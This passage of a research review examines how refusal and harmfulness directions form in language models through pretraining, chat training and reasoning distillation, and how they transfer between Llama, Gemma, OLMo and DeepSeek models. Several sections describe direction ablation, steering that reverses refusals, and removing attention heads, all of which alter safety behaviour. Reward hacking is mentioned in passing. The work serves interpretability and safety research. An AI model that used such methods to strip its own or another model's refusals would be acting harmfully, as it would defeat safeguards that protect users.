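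The paper also suggests that the 85% could arise because supervised fine-tuning leaves a model more inclined to refuse, and the DPO stage in Llama Instruct's training may have reduced this inclination. This is possible, but the two models also differ in their developers and data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of DPO. A DPO model trained from the Tulu SFT checkpoint would be a better comparison.

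### How addition can succeed where ablation fails

Backward transfer worked in Qwen and Gemma, but forward transfer gave mixed results, and addition and ablation did not always lead to the same conclusion. A small example with two numbers per activation shows how all of this can happen even if the mechanism for refusing never changes.

Suppose both models refuse whenever the first coordinate is above 2, and harmless requests are at (1, 1) in both. In the chat model, harmful requests are at (3, 1), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the coordinate that determines refusal. In the base model, harmful requests average (2, 4), so the difference is (1, 3), which mostly reflects the second coordinate. That coordinate could be subject matter, or anything else that separates the two sets of prompts without causing refusal. The cosine between the two directions is 2/(2 × √10),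 or about 0.32.

Adding twice the base direction to a harmless request in the chat model gives (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 3) = (3, 7). The first coordinate is now above 2, so the model refuses. Ablating the base direction from a harmful request at (3, 1) gives:

(3, 1) − 0.6 × (1, 3) = (2.4, −0.8)

The 0.6 is the dot product of (3, 1) and (1, 3), 6, divided by the squared length of (1, 3), 10. The first coordinate has fallen only from 3 to 2.4, so the model still refuses. With addition, a researcher can increase the multiplier until even a poorly aligned vector is enough to cross the threshold, but ablation has no multiplier to increase because it can only remove the component along the vector.

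The effect of adding a direction depends heavily on the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1, the harmless request moves to (2, 4), which is not above the threshold, so the model accepts it. Du, Li and colleagues added every vector at its original length, so the 8% in Llama Instruct might have been higher with a larger multiplier. Their Qwen check is consistent with this. Adding the base direction had only a modest effect on harmless prompts, but it raised the chat model's refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 100%, as Qwen's own direction did. The harmful prompts that the model had accepted were presumably already close to refusal, so a small shift was enough.

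The same example accounts for backward transfer. Take a harmful request at (2.2, 4) in the base model, which the base model just refuses.

| Request | Chat direction ablated | Base direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, (2.2, 4) | (0, 4), accepts | (0.78, −0.26), accepts |
| Chat model, (3, 1) | (0, 1), accepts | (2.4, −0.8), still refuses |

As in Gemma, both directions work in the base model, but only the chat direction works in the chat model. The base direction works in the base model because harmful requests there have a large second coordinate, so ablation subtracts a large multiple of the vector, which also removes some of the first coordinate. In the chat model the second coordinate is small, so ablation subtracts much less. Backward addition also works, since adding the chat direction to a harmless request in the base model gives (3, 1), a refusal.

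The example shows only that an unchanged mechanism could have produced these results. It also does not match the Llama base model, where ablating the base direction should have worked but did not.

It would help to test Llama Instruct's refusal direction on the base model. If it removed the base model's refusals, that would be good evidence that the mechanism existed before chat training and that the direction estimated from the base model was inaccurate. Du, Li and colleagues write that refusal directions transfer backward, but they rely on Kissane and colleagues for this, and their own refusal experiments only test transfer from earlier to later models.

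### The reasoning model is a sibling of the chat model

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the Llama 3.1 base model, so it shares a base model with Llama Instruct but was not trained from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started the larger distilled Llama, with 70 billion parameters, from a chat model.

| Model | Parent | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Meta |
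| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Allen Institute for AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (chat) | DeepSeek |

The 8B distilled model started from a base model and never had Llama Instruct's safety training, so comparing it with Llama Instruct cannot show that reasoning training eroded its safety, as people sometimes claim. The base model refused about a fifth of harmful prompts in the test by Du, Li and colleagues. The distilled model does refuse some requests, since Yamaguchi and colleagues assembled a set of prompts that all four of their reasoning models refused. If the distilled model refuses more often than the base model on the same test, then distillation strengthened refusal, even if the distilled model still refuses far less often than Llama Instruct.

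Any refusals the distilled model learned in distillation would have come through its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The teacher's safety reward scored its written reasoning as well as its final answer, which in principle could teach a model to reason safely and not just to end with a refusal. But DeepSeek used general instructions, and the helpfulness and safety rewards that came with them, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. It kept this phase short because longer training on preference-based rewards risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the reward is meant to encourage.

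Measuring the erosion of refusal requires starting with a model that refuses. Cao and colleagues started with Llama Instruct, which complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After brief fine-tuning on one of three sets of ordinary instructions or coding tasks, it complied with 34% to 59%. After the same amount of training on mathematical word problems or medical exam questions, it complied with 0.3% to 1.4%. The effect therefore depends heavily on the training data, even with the same parent model and training recipe. These results don't show that training on long reasoning is harmless, because the word problems are much shorter than the reasoning in DeepSeek's samples. The 70B distilled Llama would allow a similar before-and-after comparison for reasoning training, though its parent had different weights from the 8B models.

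*Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports a more controlled comparison, in which researchers trained the Llama 3.1 base model in three ways to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One version learned from plain replies, another from replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and a third from preferences between replies. In all three, the refusal direction moved away from the base model's. The directions in the plain and preference-trained versions stayed closer to each other than either was to the direction in the reasoning version. Repeating the experiment with Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B gave the same result.

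Yet the Llama version that reasons gave harmful replies to 6.7% of 420 direct and disguised harmful requests, compared with 34.3% for the plain version and 65.5% for the base model. So a reasoning model can have a refusal direction far from a chat model's without being less safe, and learning to reason before answering does not by itself weaken refusal. However, the reasoning here was specifically about safety, while most of DeepSeek's reasoning samples are about other things. The paper also compares directions only by cosine similarity and does not move them between models.

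### A backtracking direction from the base model

The best evidence that anything passes from the Llama base model to its distilled version concerns backtracking rather than refusal. Reasoning models often backtrack, which means they break off a line of thought and try another, usually starting with "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the distilled Llama had learned this behaviour from scratch.

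They collected 300 pieces of written reasoning and had GPT-4o mark where backtracking occurred. They ran the base model over this text and computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 10. They took the activations from a few tokens before each backtracking sentence, usually at the start of the previous sentence, to capture whatever leads up to backtracking. They computed a second vector from the distilled model's activations on the same text.

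The two vectors had a cosine of about 0.74, and adding either one made the distilled model write "Wait" far more often. Neither produced any backtracking in the base model at any strength. Random noise also increased backtracking in the distilled model, but only slightly. The base model's vector did not directly raise the probability of the word "wait", so later layers must have turned it into backtracking.

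In their summary of the work, Ward and colleagues suggest that the vector represents a concept that the base model already tracks but only the reasoning model has learned to use for backtracking. They do not know what the concept is. They tried "uncertainty" but got no clear result.

Ward and colleagues measure backtracking roughly, by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". With the distilled model's own vector, these rose from 0.7% of words to 52% at the most effective setting, so frequent that the text was no longer reasoning. The vector is also active in much text without backtracking, and backtracking sometimes happens when it is inactive. They therefore describe the vector as one part of the mechanism, in one model.

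The result still matters for refusal because it shows that a direction from the base model can have a large effect in the distilled model. The two models therefore share enough of a coordinate system for such tests to make sense. If a base refusal direction failed in the distilled model, researchers could not simply attribute the failure to mismatched coordinates.

The backtracking direction works when moved from the base model to the distilled model, but not the other way. Gemma's refusal direction shows the reverse asymmetry, since it works when moved from the chat model to the base model but largely fails from base to chat. This may be because base models can already refuse but cannot yet backtrack, so the chat model's refusal vector can trigger an existing behavior in the base model and the backtracking vector cannot. Harmfulness in the distilled Llama could resemble backtracking, with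 the concept already present in the base model and distillation teaching the model to refuse because of it. Researchers could test this guess with the same method.

### A bias direction that has little effect

*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, a 2026 workshop abstract by Liu and Sreedhar, reports a less encouraging result with the same distilled model. Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 test items covering 11 well-known kinds of bias in judgement, such as ignoring how common something is when estimating its probability, and measured how often a model gave the tempting wrong answer.

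In Llama Instruct, steering along a direction found with a probe changed how often the model gave tempting wrong answers. On the three kinds of bias to which the models were most vulnerable, changing the steering strength from +5 to −5 steadily raised the rate of these answers from 31% to 69%, with no incoherent replies. In the distilled model, the same protocol changed the rate by at most 5 percentage points, without consistently raising or lowering it, although a probe could still detect the bias in the model's activations.

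Liu and Sreedhar applied the protocol at four layers of the distilled model, including the one where a probe detected the bias best. If they refitted the direction for that model, then the steering method failed to transfer, and the result doesn't show whether the distilled model shares a bias direction with its sibling. They claim only that a fixed vector at this scale can fail, and they leave open whether stronger, better calibrated or variable interventions would work.

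Steering strength could explain much of the difference from the backtracking study. The distilled model's own backtracking vector also did little at low strengths, bringing "wait" and "hmm" to only 2% of words at a strength of 4, compared with 52% at 12. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies may scale their vectors differently. The long reasoning before each answer may also matter, because it gives the model many chances to recover from constant steering. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Direction* that steering reversed the distilled Llama's refusals in 39% of cases when they kept its written reasoning fixed, and in 70% when they removed the reasoning.

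### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that takes a refusal direction from the Llama base model or Llama Instruct and applies it to the distilled model. Such direct tests seem to be rare for reasoning models in general. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions from the distilled model's own activations, so their results do not show where those directions came from. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports transferring refusal interventions between model families, including into a reasoning model, but transfer between models with no shared parent cannot show inheritance.

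The experiment on chat models would need some changes to work here. The stock-phrase score would not work, because a reasoning model's output opens with its thinking and any refusal comes later. The base model's direction would have to be measured against the distilled model's own, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a reasoning model's own direction works less reliably than ablating a chat model's. If the base direction removed half as many refusals as the distilled model's own, that would count as substantial transfer, even if most refusals remained.

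Llama Instruct's direction may be more useful to try than the base model's, because the base model's is a poor estimate. Tulu SFT's direction works in Llama Instruct, and neither model descends from the other. If Llama Instruct's direction also worked in the distilled model, then models from three developers with different data and different aims would have overlapping refusal directions. Their shared base model would then be the most likely source.

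## OLMo: harmfulness and refusal directions followed through training

Researchers can compare the finished Llama models but cannot see how their directions developed, because Meta has not released Llama 3.1's intermediate checkpoints or training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases both for its OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a release that covers every stage of training and includes the data used at each. Researchers can therefore study when a direction appears and, in principle, which training examples produced it.

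*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used a probe to identify the preference data responsible, and the behaviour fell significantly when the team removed those examples and retrained the model. Ai2 points out that this work required the preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes as well as the finished model.

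One 2026 study tracks the harmfulness direction in OLMo from the untrained network to the finished chat model, and another from the same year tracks the refusal direction from the base model onwards.

### Seven kinds of harm in 39 checkpoints

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi) studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Thirty-five precede the finished base model, including one from before any training. The other four are the base model, the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and the final chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct.

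The harmful prompts came from the seven most common categories in BeaverTails, a public dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each category had 1,000 prompts for finding a direction and about 150 for testing it. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. At every checkpoint, the researchers computed a difference in means for each category and another for all the categories combined.

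They used layer 15 for every checkpoint because the direction best separated harmful from harmless prompts at that layer in the final chat model. Using one layer makes the checkpoints easier to compare, but it favours the later ones, since an earlier checkpoint might represent harm more clearly at another layer.

### High scores from an untrained network

The team first used each direction as a probe and measured how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Even the untrained network scored around 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

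An untrained network's activations depend on which tokens are in the prompt, even though the network has learned nothing about harm. If BeaverTails prompts use words that are rare in Alpaca prompts, the average activations of the two sets will differ. The difference in means can then separate new prompts from the same datasets by vocabulary alone.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) had found a similar problem in finished chat models. Its probes scored above 98% on new prompts from the datasets used to train them, but a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probe trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca recognised only 29% of the harmful prompts in another dataset, HarmBench. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets.

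To find out what the probes were responding to, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". On one dataset, a Llama probe correctly classified only 21% of these cleaned prompts as harmless, but 96% after GPT-4o also rephrased them. The probes also responded to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

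These results are a serious problem for using such a probe as a detector, but they do not show that the models lack a representation of harm. A probe can rank prompts correctly and still misplace the boundary between harmful and harmless on a new dataset. The word-counting classifier shows only that a probe could succeed without a concept of harm, so a high score is not evidence that the model has one.

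Pace and colleagues used several controls to separate learned harmfulness from these cues. When a language model rephrased the test prompts, early scores in some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so some cue evidently remained. They then tested the directions on harmful prompts paired with the cleaned versions from Wang, Wei and colleagues, which have the same structure. On these pairs, the untrained network scored near chance, and scores rose fairly steadily over training. When the cleaned versions were also rephrased, the high early scores returned because the two sets again differed in form.

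The test with cleaned prompts is the best evidence here that pretraining produces a readable representation of harmful content. The representation could still be fairly shallow, since "bomb" and "bread" differ as words as well as in what they imply. Most published probe results for refusal and harmfulness have no untrained network for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of their accuracy comes from differences between words.

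### Three blocks of similar directions

The researchers next used cosine similarity to compare the general harmfulness direction between every pair of checkpoints. The directions were similar within each of three blocks, and similarity dropped at the boundaries: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and everything from SFT onwards. In every category, the largest single shift came between the base model and SFT. DPO and the final stage changed the direction little after that.

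SFT may have changed the model's whole representation, including the harmfulness direction, without changing its concept of harm. All seven categories shifted at nearly the same times, and the average activation for harmless prompts moved in step with the harmful ones over training. If every direction in a model rotates together, including those that later layers read, the cosine with the old direction falls even though the model still works the same way.

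Pace and colleagues leave open whether one simple transformation could account for most of the change. Researchers could fit a rotation between the base and SFT checkpoints using ordinary text, then check whether it turns the base harmfulness direction into the SFT one. If it did, the low cosine would be little evidence of a change specific to harmfulness.

They also could not say how many training steps separate the base and SFT checkpoints, so the size of the shift may partly reflect the amount of training. However, supervised fine-tuning on only 20,000 prompts moved refusal directions in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*.

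The relations between the directions for different kinds of harm seem to settle much earlier than the directions themselves. Each category's similarity to the general harm direction changed sharply in the first few thousand steps and then stayed fairly stable. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to general harm, while privacy stayed furthest away. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six broad moral concepts in OLMo 2 1B. The relative positions of their directions settled by steps 2,000 to 5,000, and the directions then slowly grew more distinct.

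Some of this early structure may again reflect vocabulary, because part of the arrangement of harm categories was already visible in the untrained Olmo network. Measurement choices can also create false patterns. In the study of moral concepts, an earlier analysis without a fixed random seed showed sudden jumps at every 5,000th step. The jumps disappeared when the researchers fixed the seed.

### Steering the chat model with earlier directions

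To test whether the final chat model responds to harmfulness directions, Pace and colleagues steered Olmo 3 Instruct by adding directions from six checkpoints at several positive and negative strengths. They used an even mix of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of them. A language model classified each reply as a refusal, an answer or incoherent text.

Directions from the earliest checkpoints often made the model incoherent. The team rescaled these vectors, suspecting they were too long, but still could not reliably control refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed refusal modestly and predictably when added in small amounts. The usable direction therefore appeared fairly early in this first stage, whose sampled checkpoints run to step 900,000. Directions from SFT and later had a much stronger effect, and adding even small amounts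 could greatly increase refusal.

This is forward transfer from pretraining into a chat model, and it worked better than in Llama, where adding the base model's direction caused few refusals. But the Llama experiment did not vary the steering strength, so its weaker result may not reflect a difference between the models.

Adding the harmfulness direction could push refusal close to 100%, but subtracting it lowered refusal only modestly. The model had room to refuse less, because a 31% refusal rate on an even mix of harmful and harmless questions means that it refused up to 62% of the harmful ones. The researchers suggest that harmfulness is only one input to refusal, which fits the separation between the two that Zhao and colleagues found. Ablating a pretraining direction from the chat model, rather than subtracting a fixed vector, would better test whether the model's refusals depend on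 that direction.

### Refusal in OLMo 2 1B

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied refusal itself in a smaller and older model, OLMo 2 1B. He compared five successive checkpoints: the base model, SFT, DPO, an intermediate RLVR checkpoint and the final Instruct model. At each checkpoint, he computed a difference-in-means direction at the position where the model computes the first token of its reply. He then measured refusal on 60 harmful prompts before and after ablating that direction.

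| Checkpoint | Refusal before ablation | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Little | Negligible |
| SFT | Nearly all prompts | Clear, but substantially smaller than later |
| DPO, RLVR and Instruct | Nearly all prompts | Larger than at SFT |

The directions at SFT and every later checkpoint were closely aligned with the final one across layers and similar to it in length. So a working refusal direction was present by the end of SFT, and DPO and RLVR mostly preserved it.

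The direction barely changed between SFT and DPO, but ablating it had a larger effect after DPO. The model may have come to depend on it more, or SFT may have left the model with a second way to refuse that DPO weakened. Refusal was also hard to remove by ablation in Tulu SFT, the Llama model that Ai2 trained by SFT alone. Two models are not enough to establish a pattern, but both results fit the idea that SFT gives models more than one way to refuse.

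OLMo's base model, like Llama's, refused little, so there was little for ablation to remove. Labunets acknowledges that his method does not rule out other mechanisms in the base model. Adding the SFT direction to the base model, as Kissane and colleagues did with chat directions, would have been more informative.

### How repeated openings could create a single direction

Refusals in training data often open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets builds on this to suggest why refusals of very different requests depend so much on one direction.

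During supervised fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the correct one. Let *r* be the first token of the refusal. For an activation at the last layer, the gradient of the loss on that token is:

*g* = *Wp* − *w*ᵣ

Here *p* is the list of probabilities the model assigned to all tokens, and *W* contains an output vector for each token. *Wp* is therefore the average output vector, weighted by these probabilities, and *w*ᵣ is the output vector of the correct token. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards *w*ᵣ and away from *Wp*.

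If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes a request about poison and a request about fraud towards the same vector. The pushes differ only in the *Wp* term. Over many examples, the shared part adds up and concentrates refusal along one direction.

The formula also suggests why later training might not change that direction. Once the model gives the refusal's first token a probability close to 1, *Wp* is almost equal to *w*ᵣ and the gradient nearly vanishes, so training on more refusals with the same opening would change very little. This is only an inference for the later stages, because Labunets derived the formula for supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and RLVR have different objectives.

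Training changes weights rather than activations, so Labunets measured how a real weight update would shift the activations. He took one very small training step on a single example, recorded how the activation changed, restored the weights and repeated this for the next example. Updates on refusals moved activations roughly along the refusal direction, towards refusal. Updates on random English words, or on the compliant replies the model gave after ablation, moved them the opposite way.

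The match was only partial. At layer 7, the main axis of the updates had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Labunets also computed these updates from the finished Instruct model, which already refused, so they show the effect of one more refusal example rather than the effect of the original examples, which the theory is about. Repeating the measurement at the base checkpoint and during SFT would test the theory more directly.

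### Counting the openings

To measure how concentrated the refusals are, Labunets uses stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors is spread. For the first tokens of *N* refusals, it has a simple formula:

stable rank = *N* / (number of refusals with the most common first token)

| First tokens of 80 refusals | Largest count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 80 | 80/80 = 1 |
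| Eight different tokens, 10 refusals each | 10 | 80/10 = 8 |
| Eight different tokens, one used 45 times and the others 5 times each | 45 | 80/45 ≈ 1.8 |

The last row shows that having several openings makes little difference if one of them dominates. These values describe only the training targets. The activations were much more concentrated than they could have been, with stable ranks of around 1 to 3 across sets of 60 prompts, where the maximum is 60.

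Labunets tested the theory by varying how refusals began. He first paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different first tokens, keeping the model fixed. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the variety of first tokens, and it was about twice as high at layer 7 as at the last layer. He then compared sets of prompts whose refusals had more or less varied openings. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in the activations, and ablating a single direction affected them somewhat less.

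For a more controlled test, he fine-tuned the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with the refusals split equally among 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings. He stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, to keep the versions comparable. More varied openings again gave a higher stable rank, and ablation removed less of the refusal.

This experiment changed the openings deliberately, so it is stronger evidence of causation than the comparison of prompt sets. But it began with a model that could already refuse, and training on 40 questions may mostly have connected a new topic to the existing mechanism. It also updated the model on one example at a time, whereas ordinary training mixes refusals with many other examples.

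Labunets notes that the five checkpoints differ in their data, objectives and number of updates, so comparing them does not show which stage caused a change. The study covers one small model family and uses small sets of English prompts, and its theory considers only the first token of each reply. He also tested ablation on the same prompts he used to find each direction, so it may be less effective on new requests than his results suggest.

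### Harmfulness before refusal

The two studies suggest that a model can learn to represent harmful requests during pretraining, before it learns to refuse them. Olmo 3 had a usable harmfulness direction by about step 100,000, while the OLMo 2 base model rarely refused and had a working refusal direction only after SFT.

SFT may build refusal on the harmfulness direction from pretraining. Refusal examples train the model to apologise and ordinary examples train it to reply helpfully, so it needs a way to tell the two kinds of request apart. If pretraining has already produced a direction that does this, connecting it to the opening of a refusal may be the easiest change for training to make. This would explain why harmfulness directions from pretraining steer the chat model, and why directions from SFT onwards steer it much more strongly. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and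 they used different models, prompts and measurements.

Ai2 added chat data to Olmo 3's base training only in a later stage called midtraining, so a direction found at step 100,000 cannot have come from that data. The earlier web text may still have contained some chatbot replies. The midtraining data included 1.1 billion tokens from the instruction set for Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 models. Since Tülu 3's training included safety prompts, the finished base model was probably trained on some refusals.

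Chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the Qwen and Gemma base models already had, but it may have created most of the mechanism in OLMo 2 1B. The difference could come from model size, pretraining data or the prompts used to test the base model.

### The chat model that came from a reasoning model

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct from the SFT checkpoint of their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, so Olmo 3 does not follow the usual order of base model, chat model, then reasoning model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the same training order for Olmo 3. The table shows the 7B models, with safety scores from Ai2's own tests.

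| Checkpoint | Trained from | Training | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | Base | 2.27 million examples, with written reasoning | 65.8 |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | About 200,000 preference pairs | 67.7 |
| Think | Think DPO | Reinforcement learning, replies of up to 32,000 tokens | 70.7 |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | 2.15 million examples, without written reasoning | 89.5 |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | About 260,000 preference pairs | 89.9 |
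| Instruct | Instruct DPO | Reinforcement learning, replies of up to 8,000 tokens | 87.6 |

Ettinger and colleagues did this because it raised the chat model's average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. The Instruct SFT model gave short answers with no trace of the earlier reasoning format. This is a small example of later training removing a visible behaviour while keeping some of the useful effects of earlier training.

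The large shift that Pace and colleagues found between base and SFT therefore probably covers two rounds of training. Their SFT checkpoint is presumably Instruct SFT, since they followed the model through to Instruct. The direction could have moved when the model learned to reason, when it learned to answer directly, or both. Measuring it in the published Think SFT checkpoint would distinguish these possibilities.

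Like the distilled Llama and Llama Instruct, Think and Instruct were both trained from a shared earlier model. If their refusal directions were similar, both directions could have come from Think SFT, so the similarity would not show that a chat model's direction had survived reasoning training.

Think SFT also included safety training. About 4% of its examples used safety prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and replies. The chat model may therefore have first learned to refuse from a reasoning model's refusals. The next round of SFT raised its safety score by almost 24 points. It could have done so by strengthening that first refusal mechanism, adding another, or both.

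### RLVR is not the same as long reasoning training

The refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B remained stable through RLVR, but this does not show that refusal survives training to reason. Labunets studied RLVR on a chat model, and this stage can be much milder than the training that produces a reasoning model. The OLMo 2 family had not learned anything like the long reasoning of Olmo 3 Think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the larger OLMo 2 7B Instruct scored 1.3%, compared with 71.6% for Olmo 3 7B Think.

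Supervised training on written reasoning may matter more than the reinforcement learning that follows it. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of the models' answers at each stage. Think lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and another 4% during DPO, then regained 4% during reinforcement learning. Models that Ai2 trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% on average. This is a reason to expect the largest internal changes during SFT, although variety of answers is a different property from refusal.

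Long reinforcement learning does not have to reduce safety either. When Ai2 extended this stage from 750 to 2,300 steps for the 32B Think model, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The training included general chat as well as mathematics and code, and a language model judged some of the replies, so the improvement may not have come from automatically checking whether answers were correct.

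Ai2 has published the checkpoints for a better test. Researchers could follow one refusal direction from the Olmo 3 base model through Think SFT, Think DPO and Think to see what each stage of long reasoning training does to it. They could also use the models trained by reinforcement learning alone to see what RLVR does without SFT. In both cases, they would need to measure the direction at the end of the prompt and just before the final answer.

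## Reasoning models whose internal refusal signal drops before the answer

A refusal signal present at the end of a prompt may fade before a reasoning model answers. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (October 2025), Qingyu Yin, Chak Tou Leong and colleagues used a probe to track this signal token by token. In many reasoning models that comply with harmful requests, the refusal score was high during the thinking and much lower at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers named this drop the refusal cliff and concluded that the models intend to refuse but that something suppresses the intention.

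If this interpretation is right, these models still have a working refusal mechanism, and something blocks its effect just before the answer. The evidence that the signal drops is fairly good. It is less clear that the signal represents an intention to refuse, mostly because of the examples used to train the probe.

### The probe and its training data

The probe is a logistic regression, which turns an activation *h* from the model's last layer into a probability of refusal:

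*p*(refusal) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For the refusal class, Yin and colleagues used harmful requests that the model had refused, taken from the public dataset AdvBench. They counted a reply as a refusal if a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" appeared in its first 32 tokens. For the other class, they used harmless prompts and compliant answers from UltraChat, a collection of chat dialogues.

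They ran each model over the request, the thinking and the fixed template tokens that close the thinking, and kept only the activation at the last token. The model computes the first token of its answer there, so this position corresponds to the last template token in a chat model.

With only 256 examples, the probe classified more than 95% of the held-out ones correctly, and the authors report that it also worked well on JailbreakBench, which they had not used for training. They trained in batches of 256 for five passes through the data, so the probe received only a handful of updates. It therefore probably captures roughly the difference between the two classes' typical activations, which would make it similar to a refusal direction measured at the end of the thinking.

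### A plateau and then a fall

Yin and colleagues then applied the probe at every position. On harmful requests, the score rises, stays high through most of the thinking, then falls steeply at the template tokens that end it. A low score at the last token means the activation there resembles those that come before an ordinary answer.

The researchers tested models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Skywork and Phi families. Those with a cliff, a sharp drop in the refusal signal before the answer, include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two distilled models that the researchers later tried to repair. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no cliff.

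These two exceptions suggest that neither reinforcement learning nor distillation produces a cliff by itself. Microsoft trained Phi-4-Reasoning on reasoning written by a stronger OpenAI model, which is distillation, as DeepSeek's method was. Alibaba used reinforcement learning for its largest Qwen3 models and distillation for the smaller ones, so Qwen3-Thinking also learned to reason by at least one of these methods.

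The cause may be the training data or the model that each developer started from. The two exceptions differ from the distilled DeepSeek models in both respects, and two cases are too few to determine which matters. A better-controlled experiment would train one parent model on several sets of reasoning data, with and without safety examples, and measure the cliff in each version.

### Cutting the thinking short

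The fall might be an artefact of the closing tokens. These tokens are fixed formatting, so their activations may differ from mid-sentence activations for reasons unrelated to refusal, and a linear probe could respond to that difference. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking also have to end their thinking but show no comparable fall, which is some evidence against this explanation.

A better test is to cut the thinking short. When Yin and colleagues did this, the cliff became smaller and the models refused more often. The closing tokens are the same whether the thinking is long or short, so the difference must come from the thinking before them.

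This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' causal finding that the written reasoning influences whether a model refuses. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a possibly related finding that some attention heads diverge from the tokens of the written reasoning and help the model refuse as it generates its reply. Both findings suggest that a model is more likely to refuse when its answer depends less on what it has just written.

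A model that has worked out how to fulfil a request over a thousand tokens of thinking has most of an answer ready. A model interrupted after fifty tokens might refuse more often only because it has less to continue from, so the difference doesn't show that long thinking suppresses an intention to refuse. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare thinking of equal length that does and does not work towards an answer.

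The position of the closing template tokens may also matter. Leong, Yin and two other researchers, cited by Yang, Meier and colleagues, argued earlier in 2025 that the safety mechanisms of chat models tend to be anchored in the template tokens. In a reasoning model, the thinking separates the closing template tokens from the request, so the text near those tokens is mostly the model's own. This could weaken refusal even if training left the safety mechanism unchanged, but nobody seems to have tested it.

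### Attention heads that lower the refusal score

Yin and colleagues next looked for the components responsible for the drop in the refusal signal. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add the result to the activation at the current one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

The researchers scored each head by its contribution to the probe's reading at the final token. This is possible because the activation is a sum of everything that the model's components have added to it. If *o*ᵢ is the output of head *i*, then before σ is applied the probe's reading splits up as:

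*w* · *h* + *b* = (sum of *w* · *o*ᵢ over all heads) + (everything else)

A head with a negative *w* · *o*ᵢ pushes the reading towards compliance. For example, if three heads contribute −1 each and all the other terms add up to 1.5, the refusal probability is σ(−1.5), or 0.18. Without them it would be σ(1.5), or 0.82. A few heads can therefore produce a large drop even if the rest of the model contributes as much towards refusal as before. This score counts only what a head adds directly, not how later layers use its output.

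A small set of heads, called refusal suppression heads, had clearly negative contributions. Their effect was tested by multiplying each head's output by a factor γ. A value of 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 removes it, and anything above 1 amplifies it. The result was also rescaled to keep its overall size stable, because otherwise the model's text could become incoherent.

Removing the 10% of heads with the most negative contributions more than doubled the refusal score at the last token. This was expected because the researchers had chosen those heads for lowering that score. A more informative result is that removing 3% of heads, about 31 in the distilled Llama, was enough to bring the share of harmful outputs below 10%.

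This is the best evidence for suppression. The researchers added no refusal vector and did no further training, so if removing a few dozen heads makes a model refuse, whatever produces the refusal was already in the weights and something else was suppressing it. This resembles the toy example of a model that needs two signals before it refuses, except that here one signal promotes refusal and another cancels it.

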